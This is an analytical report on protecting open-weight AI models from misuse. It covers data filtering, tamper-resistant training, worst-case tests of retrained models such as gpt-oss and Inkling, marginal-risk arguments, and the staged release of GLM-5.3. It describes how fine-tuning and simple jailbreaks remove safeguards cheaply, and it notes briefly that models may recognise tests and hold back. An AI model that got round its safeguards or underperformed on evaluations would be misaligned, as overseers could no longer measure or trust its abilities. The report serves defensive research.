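Hacking is a harder case for filtering because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model trained without text about software flaws couldn't help defenders find them, and it would probably be a worse programmer too. Bengio and colleagues note that this also gives companies a commercial reason not to filter. Filtering may also fail if the subject is too narrow. Casper and colleagues cite work in which filtering a whole scientific field left a lasting gap in a model's knowledge, but filtering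 a niche topic didn't. The model may have been able to fill the smaller gap from related material.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* concludes that filtering is hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses, but still safer than relying on the safeguards developers currently add after pretraining. Tse and colleagues rank filtering among the most durable defenses available, but caution that researchers don't yet know which training text produces which abilities.

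Developers have been slow to filter for specific dangers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining text, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Removing personal data should have a lasting effect, because a model can't infer a fact as precise as a home address. But nothing in the report suggests that the filtering reduced Beam's knowledge of weapons.

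### Training a model to resist change

Once a model is finished, its developer can't filter the training data without starting again, so many researchers have looked for safeguards that can be added afterwards. Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model. Tamper-resistant training aims to make unlearning or refusal training hard to reverse.

The best-known method is TAR, from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They first give the model an ordinary safeguard. They then repeatedly simulate tampering, check how harmful the tampered model would be, and adjust the original weights so that the next attempt achieves less. In simplified form, the training program looks for weights θ that minimize

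λ₁ · average L_harm(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_keep(θ).

attack(θ) stands for the weights after simulated tampering, and the average covers several kinds of attack. L_harm is low if the tampered model still can't do the harmful task. L_keep is low if the untampered model still predicts ordinary text well and processes it much as before. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance these two aims. Without the second term, the program could achieve the first aim by filling the model with random numbers, which would make it useless.

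When the researchers designed L_harm to maximize the attacker's training error, the model learned to produce huge errors for the first few steps of the attack and then recovered. Maximizing the tampered model's uncertainty about the next token worked better, and that uncertainty eventually lasted through the whole simulated attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues first claimed that their safeguards withstood up to 5,000 steps of further training. In a later version of the paper, they lowered this to hundreds of steps, in tests with up to 26 attacks. Other developers have also reported that their safeguards withstood thousands of steps or more. But Casper and colleagues found that when outsiders do the testing, the best results are only around several hundred steps. Bengio and colleagues cite studies that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples.

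Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, investigated the discrepancy. They repeated the developers' own tests of TAR and one other method, using the models the developers had published, with small changes. One of the original tests used no randomness, so the attack ran identically every time. Letting the attack vary randomly between runs was alone enough to make both safeguards fail in some of them. Minor differences in software or in the wording of the test questions could also reverse a result.

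An attacker needs only one success, so the average result of a few attempts is a poor guide to a safeguard's strength. If a safeguard defeats 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 20 has an 88% chance of getting through at least once. A developer who sees three test attacks fail might reasonably but wrongly think the safeguard is strong. Developers also tend to train against a narrow range of attacks and test against similar ones, while outsiders can try other kinds.

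Qi and colleagues also found that supposedly unlearned knowledge often remained in the model and was easy to recover. A low score on a multiple-choice benchmark doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, since the model may have learned to do badly on that kind of question. O'Brien and colleagues had the opposite problem, with models that seemed to contain more knowledge than they did because they were good at guessing.

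The 2026 results from Hossain and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their 21 models included five with published defenses against tampering. The worst-case score was 0.12 lower for the model with TAR than for the same model without it, a real improvement, but accuracy on the general test was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. The researchers also applied seven defenses to each of three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. These tests measured refusals, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues' main claim for TAR was about restricting weapons knowledge, so the tests don't settle how durable that restriction is.

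Some defenses helped against a deliberately weak attack. With careful tuning, one of them reduced a Qwen model's score after such an attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, neither of the two defenses in this experiment kept any model's score below 0.82.

Qi and colleagues compare safeguards to safes, which are rated by how well they resist burglary. One common rating means only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of ordinary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could likewise state which kinds of tampering a safeguard withstood and how much effort the testers put in. That description would have to cover more than retraining, because *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that some users can get around safeguards without changing the weights.

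Casper and colleagues suggested that tamper-resistant methods might work better during pretraining than after it. Glarou and Jaggi tried this in *DETER* (2026), using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical text out of the main training data. At intervals during pretraining, they also showed the model medical text and adjusted its weights to make it worse at predicting that text.

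They then measured how much medical text a model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At one billion weights, the suppressed model needed more than 20 times as much as a model that had only been filtered. Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse at predicting the text it was supposed to learn, although this trade-off improved as models grew. The result is promising, but the models are small, and outside testers have overturned similar claims.

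### What a longer-lasting safeguard buys

Anyone with the skill and equipment to run a hundred steps can probably run 10,000, because even that many take little time or money. The longest attacks by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two data-center chips. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the probable cost at about $200. Casper and colleagues think that thousands of steps could take only minutes and cost as little as tens of dollars.

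Larger models cost more to retrain. If the cost of each step grows in proportion to the number of weights and the number of steps stays the same, $200 for a model with 6.9 billion weights becomes about $29,000 for one with a trillion. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which would lower the figure. The forum post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps changes with model size, so the cost could be far higher or lower. Even $29,000 is a small sum if thousands of people then download the retrained model.

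The text needed for retraining may be a bigger obstacle than the computing power. The WMDP questions and their accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to create, and they cover only a fairly harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues expect that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble good material, though they say nobody knows how good it has to be. Anyone who assembles it can reuse it on the next model or share it.

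Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is useful against the trade in modified models, even though the computing needed to reverse it costs little. Most people who publish models without refusals only have to change how a model responds. A well-filtered model changed in this way would agree to help with a biological weapon but give vague or wrong answers. Restoring the knowledge would take material and expertise that few hobbyists are likely to have. A state laboratory or a well-funded group could still do it, and a user with the right documents could supply them in the conversation.

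For harms that need no special knowledge, a more durable refusal mainly protects against accidents. It might survive harmless further training of the clinic's assistant, or a half-hearted attempt to remove it. It does little to stop a fraudster who can download a version that someone else has already modified.

Even good filtering protects the public only as long as people can't download an equally capable model trained on the material that was filtered out. If one developer removes dangerous virology from its training data and a competitor releases a similar model without removing it, anyone looking for that knowledge will choose the competitor's model.

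## Testing what a modified model could do

Suppose a developer sends a new model a thousand harmful requests before release, and the model refuses 990 of them. If the developer only hosts the model, that result is a reasonable guide to how the model will respond to customers who ask plainly, but if the developer publishes the weights, people will also run modified versions that the test did not cover.

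A released model's test score can understate what a modified copy could do, as OpenAI's gpt-oss shows. On one of the company's tests, which requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues then trained a copy to comply and to do better at biology, and that copy beat the human experts' score of about 20%.

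Testing a model as shipped therefore gives only a lower bound on its danger. People who download a model can always leave it unchanged, so the worst they can get from it is at least as bad as what the shipped version offers. Worst-case testing raises that bound. The testers remove the safeguards, train up the dangerous skills and measure again. They may still miss the change that works best, so

danger of the shipped version ≤ danger of the worst version the testers made ≤ true worst case.

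How close the testers get to the true worst case depends on their skill, time and money. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) also argues against relying on tests that only vary the request and read the reply, because some attackers can change the model itself.

### The safety gap

The difference between a model's dangerous abilities with and without its safeguards is its safety gap. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimated it for two families of open models by multiplying two numbers:

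effective dangerous capability = compliance × accuracy.

A model needs both compliance and accuracy to be dangerous. For biology, compliance is the share of 283 questions about biological weapons that the model agrees to answer, and accuracy is its score on the harmless biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark.

As released, most of the Llama 3 models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous questions, but they complied with up to 95% after the researchers removed the models' safeguards. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which ranged from about 55% for the model with one billion weights to about 85% for the one with 405 billion.

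The gap grows with size even if both models go from 3% compliance to 95%. It would be 0.92 × 0.55, or 0.51, for the small model and 0.92 × 0.85, or 0.78, for the large one, and the whole difference comes from what the models know. As shipped, they would score 0.02 and 0.03, so a developer who tested only the shipped versions would think them about equally safe.

Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Two families are a small sample, and the product is a rough measure. It overstates the danger if a model is worse at open-ended harmful questions than at harmless multiple-choice ones. The small models' scores are also inflated, because a model can guess many of the biology answers from their length alone. The real gap may therefore grow faster with size than the measured one.

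The researchers also looked at what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published about their own safety tests. They found no sign that any of the three had tested a model with its safeguards removed.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues modified gpt-oss as a well-funded attacker might. They assumed a team that had machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, they trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to comply with requests. It refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They trained other versions to be as capable as possible in either biology or cybersecurity. The biology training included a web browser, and the cybersecurity training used practice hacking challenges. OpenAI published none of these versions.

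OpenAI's safety policy also tracks whether a model could speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues left this out because gpt-oss was far below the policy's "High" threshold for that ability, and a little extra training was unlikely to raise it that far. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get otherwise.

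They compared the biology version with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had judged to be below High. They used a version of o3 that had no refusals, to approximate what a determined person might get from a hosted model by using jailbreaks or splitting a harmful request into innocent parts.

| Biology test | What it asks for | Modified gpt-oss against the open models | Against o3 |
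|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how, in multiple-choice form | About level with Kimi K2 | One point higher |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly above DeepSeek | Lower |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on creating a biological threat | No clear difference from any of the three | Lower |
| TroubleshootingBench | Causes of failed experiments, from 52 unpublished protocols | Clearly above them | Lower |

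On ProtocolQA, the model scored below the experts' 54%, even though part of the extra training targeted that skill. The nonprofit SecureBio ran four more biology tests with OpenAI. On average, the modified versions did about as well as o3 and scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

The training achieved much less in cybersecurity. The modified model did slightly better on professional-level hacking challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. On five simulated networks, four of them rated easy, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so training it to comply could not raise its scores. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach.

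Repeated attempts would have helped an attacker more. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. An attacker can make that many attempts when searching a copy of the software for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system are likely to attract attention.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, without significantly advancing the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that even the modified model did not reach High in either domain. OpenAI published the weights and the study in August 2025, and Wallace and colleagues state that the results contributed to the decision to release the models.

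Wallace and colleagues gave the rival open models no extra training and, in most tests, no browser. Those models would probably have scored higher with both, so the comparison probably overstates the increase from gpt-oss, which makes the conclusion that it is small more believable. When they compared the released gpt-oss without browsing, another open model scored at or near its level on most biology tests.

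The conclusion about the High threshold is less certain. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and that someone could train the model further on the kind of text OpenAI had filtered out. The model may also have been only slightly below the threshold. Less than three weeks before its release, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Agent, a closed product that it treated as High in biology.

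### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

In July 2026, Thinking Machines reported on three kinds of tests of its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. In the first kind, its own staff tested what the models knew about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether the models could use that knowledge in realistic settings. They also tried a broad range of other harmful requests, including some that involved using tools, and prompts that combined text with images or sound. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

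Four outside organizations got early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for ways to make it break the company's rules for its behavior. Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, in conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and weapons. Apollo Research looked for behavior that could lead to a loss of human control, such as scheming, sabotage or recognizing when it was being tested. None of them found abilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk above what existing open models allow, or safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have.

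Thinking Machines trained variants of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its weapons and cybersecurity tests. The variants offered no new help and remained comparable to existing open models. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk. It also considered whether the models' handling of images and sound, or the ease of customizing them, might make existing dangerous abilities easier to access.

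### What the two studies leave untested

| | gpt-oss | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the retraining | Compliance, and greater skill in biology or hacking | Compliance |
| Tests of the retrained versions | Biology and cybersecurity | Cybersecurity and four kinds of weapons |
| Compared with | Three named open models and o3 | Unnamed open models |
| Outside testing | SecureBio, including the retrained versions | Four organizations with early access to Inkling |
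| Published results | Scores and comparisons | Conclusions without scores |

The retrained Inkling is the same model without its refusals, much like what a hobbyist might publish, while the retrained gpt-oss is closer to what a professional team could build. Retraining improved gpt-oss's biology results by adding skill as well as compliance, so Inkling's worst case may be more dangerous than its tests show. However, Thinking Machines tested its shipped model for many more harms, and OpenAI's study would not have detected a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

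Readers can also check OpenAI's reasoning more easily if the company publishes the scores and names the models it compared. Without those details, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether "comparable to existing open-weight models" means level with the strongest of them or with the average.

Both studies describe what testers could achieve at the time. A model's weights stay the same after release, but the software around the model improves, and people find better ways to train it. Casper and colleagues cite cases where fairly simple additions raised a model's abilities well above what its developer had advertised, and say that researchers understand this poorly for open models. Tse and colleagues add that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model held back during a worst-case test, the result would understate the risk.

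In a survey that predates Inkling, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported tests like these before release. There was also no standard procedure for the tests, and each kind of tampering has so many possible settings that trying them all would be impractical. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers could miss serious risks or add superficial safeguards that happen to do well on the tests they choose. Outsiders can run their own tests, as they did with GLM-5.3, but the developer still decides whether to publish.

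### Risk compared with what?

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both justified their releases partly by comparing them with models that people could already download. The quantity they were trying to estimate is the marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it.

The marginal risk of a release can be negative if the release helps defenders more than attackers. According to Bengio and colleagues, there was broad agreement by January 2025 that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk.

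*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known method for estimating it. The method's six steps apply to the fake bank texts roughly as follows.

1. Identify the threat, including who is behind it and what resources they have. Here it is a small gang with a home computer.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Gangs already write such messages themselves or copy old ones.
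3. Describe the existing defenses, such as spam filters and the bank's checks on unusual logins.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Do gangs with an open model reach more people, or steal more from each, than gangs without one?
5. Judge how easily society could defend against whatever is new. The bank might stop using codes that a customer can be talked into revealing.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example that filters catch machine-written messages as often as human ones.

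Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. None of the six is enough on its own to show that open models increase the risk, though that doesn't make them wrong. The gaps also help explain why the debate had been so heated, because researchers who seemed to disagree had often examined different steps of the framework.

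The framework leads to different conclusions for different harms. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged it considerable. Open image models had made such pictures much easier to produce, and victims had few good defenses.

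The conclusion about software flaws depended on the stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defense. That assumption looks doubtful now that GLM-5.3 can cheaply turn recent Firefox fixes into working attacks. The framework still works, but someone has to repeat the analysis as models improve.

The answer also depends on the baseline, because a model that adds nothing to what other downloadable models offer may still add a lot to what a search engine offers. Kapoor and colleagues allow for several baselines, including the same model behind a hosted service, but warn against assuming that the hosted version is safe, since its safeguards can fail too. According to Tse and colleagues, most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines.

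Even a good estimate of marginal risk would not be enough to decide whether to publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover how the risks compare with the benefits, what society loses when a developer withholds a model, or dangers nobody has thought of.

### Ten small steps

The main objection to judging models by marginal risk is that small increases add up. Suppose the chance of a serious attack with an open model is 1% a year, and ten developers release models one after another, each raising the chance by a fifth. The first release raises it from 1% to 1.2%, and the tenth from about 5.2% to 6.2%. Each developer can truthfully report a modest increase over the models already available, yet the yearly risk is now about six times what it was. If the tests are too imprecise to detect a difference of a fifth, every developer can report no measurable increase.

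The arithmetic of the individual comparisons is correct. If R₀ is the risk at the start and R₁₀ the risk after the tenth release, the ten marginal risks add up to exactly R₁₀ − R₀, but no developer is responsible for that total. The problem is worse if two companies are about to publish equally capable models and each counts the other's as already available. Both then estimate their own marginal risk at zero, although the public would be safer if neither published.

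The baseline has risen considerably since 2025. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2, but a developer making the same comparison today would have to use Kimi K3.1 Pro. That developer could release a far more dangerous model than gpt-oss and still report a small marginal risk. Open models trail closed ones by four months on Epoch AI's index. Those four months amount to eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the baseline can shift noticeably within a few months.

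Wallace and colleagues raise this objection and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, because open models could reach high or critical levels over a series of releases without any clear jump.

Defenders of marginal risk can answer that it is still the right measure for a single decision. If the tenth developer in the example withholds its model, the yearly risk is 5.2% instead of 6.2%, but the public loses whatever good the model would have done. This is a strong argument about the tenth release, but every earlier developer could have made it too.

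A fixed threshold limits this accumulation directly because it doesn't move when competitors release models. If the limit were 4% a year, the eighth release in the example would be the first to exceed it, however little it added to the seventh. A model could pass one kind of test and fail the other, and OpenAI used both for gpt-oss. It asked whether an attacker could bring the model up to High, which is a fixed standard, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

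Fixed thresholds depend on accurate measurement, and "meaningful help to novices" is hard to measure. They also bind only the developers who adopt them. Once a competitor has published a model that exceeds a threshold, developers who stayed below it will be tempted to argue that exceeding it no longer makes a difference.

Someone could also review the cumulative risk at regular intervals by comparing the best open models with those from a year or two earlier instead of last month's. In the example, a review after the fifth release would find that the risk had risen by a factor of 2.5. A government institute would be better suited to this than a company, because the review concerns the whole field and no single developer can act on it. For individual models, Tse and colleagues propose fixed triggers for a new evaluation, since a comparison on release day can't show what later fine-tuning will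 do.

The example also assumes that defenses don't change. If banks, laboratories and software makers adapt between releases, the risk can level off or fall even as models improve. Thinking Machines relies on this when it argues that a model too risky to open today may be safer to open later. But the risk can just as easily rise if defenses don't keep up, and in cybersecurity, strong open releases are now only months apart.

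### How much testing a model needs

Few projects could repeat OpenAI's study, which took experts, specialist data and a great deal of computing. That much effort would be absurd for a one-billion-weight Portuguese assistant that scores near chance on school exams. The safety gap is a reason to test larger models more thoroughly, because removing the safeguards from a model with little knowledge exposes few dangerous abilities.

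Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, argue that existing evaluation practices, designed largely for closed models, fail to account for the distinct risks of open ones, and propose what they call proportional evaluation. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met the first four approaches on their list, and most met none. So developers usually test too little, and proportional evaluation would require most developers of strong models to do more.

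Tse and colleagues argue that the depth of testing should depend on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them should get the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) applies a similar idea to the release itself, making the degree of openness depend on demonstrated safety and the context of use.

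*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) looks at the cost of tests that regulators require. A test has to be informative enough to be worth running, and if two tests are equally effective, the developer should be able to use the less burdensome one. Researchers would have to publish the costs of their tests along with the results to make that choice possible, but they seldom publish the costs.

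Developers could use a cheap test of general ability to decide which models need expensive testing of modified versions. The gpt-oss results give this some support, since the model's biology skills were about what its general ability would suggest. The test would work less well for a model trained specifically on biology or hacking, which could be dangerous despite mediocre general ability. It would also miss harms that take little skill, such as the fake bank texts, though developers can find those without a million-dollar study.

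## Releasing in stages: the case of GLM-5.3

Before release, a developer can only guess from its tests what strangers will do with a model. In a staged release, the developer lets some of them use it first, starting with a few trusted partners and widening access step by step, possibly ending with public weights. Z.ai briefly staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, after the model became better at hacking than the company expected.

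### From trusted partners to open download

Tse and colleagues place release strategies on a spectrum from a fully closed service to fully open weights. The table shows five steps along it.

| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can learn | What it can still reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners | A few organizations under agreement | What skilled testers can make the model do | Access, safeguards and the model itself |
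| Monitored hosted access | Customers with an account | How honest and hostile users behave, from logs | The same, but not what users have already done with replies |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers who train a copy on the developer's computers | What people want to change, and how well safeguards survive it | The same, including the customers' copies |
| Gated download | Approved applicants, on their own machines | Who has the weights, and for what stated purpose | Only future downloads |
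| Open download | Anyone | Download counts, public derivatives and whatever outsiders report | Almost nothing |

Hosted fine-tuning is the closest a developer can get to testing open weights before releasing them. It can show how well refusals survive when a clinic trains the model on its appointments. It shows much less about what criminals would do, because they have little reason to upload harmful examples to a company that might read them. Tse and colleagues also point out a risk in hosted fine-tuning itself, which is that customers' training can override the model's safeguards.

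The developer loses most of its control at the gated download stage. It can still test, restrict or delete a retrained copy on its own computers, but an approved applicant gets their own copy of the weights. Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a demonstration page, copies the application form for Z.ai's security partners into the site's gated-access feature, with a manual review of each request. The review can't stop an approved applicant from passing the files on. If 200 organizations receive the weights and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 87%. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly.

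### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 sorts models into three zones by the risk that remains after safeguards.

In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable, both from the original model and from modified copies that no longer refuse requests. The developer can publish the weights with documentation and follow up on reports of how people use them. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the sites that distribute the files take extra measures. The developer might widen access gradually, admit only vetted researchers and auditors, or offer a hosted service while it considers whether to publish the weights. A model in the red zone has crossed a red line, meaning an unacceptable outcome in a field such as cyberattack or biological weapons, and the developer suspends the release. If a model turns out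 to be red after its weights are public, nobody can recall it, so hosting sites, defenders and others have to respond.

To decide where a model belongs, a developer considers where people will run it, who might misuse it, what dangerous things it makes possible and how well society can withstand the harm. A model crosses a threshold when the first three factors together outweigh society's ability to withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgment and give no formula. A model that is too risky to publish one year could therefore be acceptable the next if defenses improve.

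They set the capability threshold lower for open models because publication makes the other conditions worse. Anyone can run the weights anywhere, without oversight, and all misusers get them at once, from casual users to well-funded teams. The relevant capability is also the most dangerous one that such a team could train into the model.

As a rough illustration, suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts to misuse a hosted model and its safeguards stop 90% of them, so 100 succeed. If no safeguard works on a downloaded copy of an open model, all 1,000 succeed. The total harm would then be the same if each successful attempt on the open model did a tenth as much damage. If the hosted safeguards stopped only half the attempts, that fraction would rise to a half. The case for a lower threshold for open models therefore depends on hosted safeguards that work, and Tse and colleagues say that higher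 thresholds for closed models assume effective internal governance. They also allow that thresholds for open models could rise over time if outside researchers find enough of the threats.

The yellow zone is the weakest part of the scheme. Most of the measures that make a yellow model tolerable work only while the developer keeps the weights private, so releasing them later is justified only if something else has changed. For example, tests may have shown less danger than the developer feared, or software makers may have fixed the flaws the model could exploit. Tse and colleagues recommend reducing the risk in repeated rounds until it is acceptable, but they give no criterion for deciding when it is.

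The framework uses GLM-5.3 to illustrate the choice of release channel, but doesn't assign the model to a zone. Z.ai co-wrote the framework, and the only source cited for the example is the company's own statement from launch day. That statement is good evidence of what Z.ai planned, but it can't show how well the plan worked.

### Two weeks without the weights

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls.

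Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from later training. As the company increased that training, cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai must have expected some improvement, because Axios reports that it had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks.

GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so a group with resources like Z.ai's could in principle have trained similar hacking skill into them. A test of GLM-5.2 that only removed its refusals would have missed that possibility.

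The table combines Z.ai's scores for its own models with figures for Anthropic's Mythos 5 from Baptista and Chen's Reuters report on the launch. Mythos 5 is a version of Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to organizations it has vetted.

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known flaws in software | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
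| ExploitBench | Progress toward a working attack on Chrome | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, six hours | Attacks built, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3's lead over Mythos 5 on CyberGym was about ten tasks out of 1,507 in a single run, which could easily be chance. GLM-5.3 was still clearly behind at turning flaws into attacks, although it had more than doubled its predecessor's scores.

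Z.ai also reported results on real software. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium to high severity. The affected software included operating systems, browser engines and network protocols, and some of the vulnerabilities were about 40 years old. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) lists the testing partners as Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security companies and laboratories, including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. The totals were public on launch day, so much of this work must have happened before August 14.

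SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reports that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use the model at once, without waiting for the two weeks to pass. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the company limited the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users under a "trusted access" program. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, which uses the model to scan a customer's code for flaws, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Z.ai ran the vetted-partner and hosted steps at the same time, and appears to have skipped hosted fine-tuning and gated download.

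The protections Z.ai added are harder to identify. KrASIA reports that the company promised more security checks and stronger safeguards. The model card documents the benchmark settings down to the time limits, but it describes no safeguards. Trusted access restricted what people could do on the hosted service, but only until they could download the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to stay registered for as long as they use the models most capable of attacks.

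### The weights and the license

The weights of the main model became public on August 28, according to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article published the next day. A piece with the same title on the Italian site noze gives the date as August 25, perhaps because Z.ai created the repository before making it public.

Accounts of the license also conflict, mainly because Z.ai released two models on different terms. GLM-5.3-Flash, with about 320 billion weights, has the standard MIT license. The main model, with 753 billion, has its own license. Cornelißen and noze both consulted its text and agree that it closely follows the MIT license, letting people use, change, fine-tune, share and sell the model, with one added condition.

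The condition applies to a company that sells access to models that gives customers real control over the inputs, parameters or training data. If the company and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months, it must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Z.ai decides the review's scope and method. As noze explains, the condition exempts products that build the model into specific features, and services that only pass requests to another host.

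A review like this could improve safeguards at the largest cloud companies, which may serve many users, but it doesn't affect smaller hosts or private copies. Since this is the only added condition, the license doesn't forbid hacking, which is still illegal.

Hardware is more of an obstacle than the license. Cornelißen lists the main model at 1,508 gigabytes uncompressed and 217 gigabytes in its smallest version, which loses a good deal of quality. A medium-quality version of 467 gigabytes just fits on an Apple desktop computer that costs a little over €10,000. Cornelißen argues that an attacker who can afford such a machine could already have paid $20 for a hosted model, so the release lowers the barrier less than the headlines suggest. The point about cost is fair, but an attacker with a private copy also avoids the provider's logs and blocks.

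By September 2, noze counted 441,348 downloads of Flash, the smaller model, and 94,403 of the main model. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests even Flash built a reliable attack on Chrome, for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, and that versions of GLM-5.3 without restrictions were already circulating. The article is an AI-written summary of another outlet's reporting, so it is weak evidence for the details.

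### What outside testers found

CAISI published its assessment on September 17 and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic published theirs on September 29. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open models are dangerous. Its results still deserve attention because they are specific enough for others to check, and Z.ai itself had reported a large increase in cyber ability.

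GLM-5.3 was compared with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking skill. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives results from two tests. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. On the second, which requires taking full control of open-source programs, it succeeded in 4 of 100 tasks, against 6 for Mythos Preview. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had scored zero on the second test.

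Anthropic counted 50 complete attacks in 410 attempts, or about 12%, far below the 54.4% that Z.ai reported for ExploitBench. The figures are compatible because Z.ai's score includes partial progress and Anthropic's does not.

Vonk also describes a less formal trial. A researcher set GLM-5.3 to work for a day on a local copy of a popular browser and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. One trial is weak evidence of how often this would work, but it shows that the model could do more than repeat known attacks.

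Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got around the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They conclude that Z.ai released the model without meaningful protection against misuse. Anthropic chose both the tests and the comparison, and other techniques might have given Claude a worse result. But even at a 64% success rate, a user who can't retrain a model would often get past the safeguards. Removing them altogether costs about $1,200, according to Vonk.

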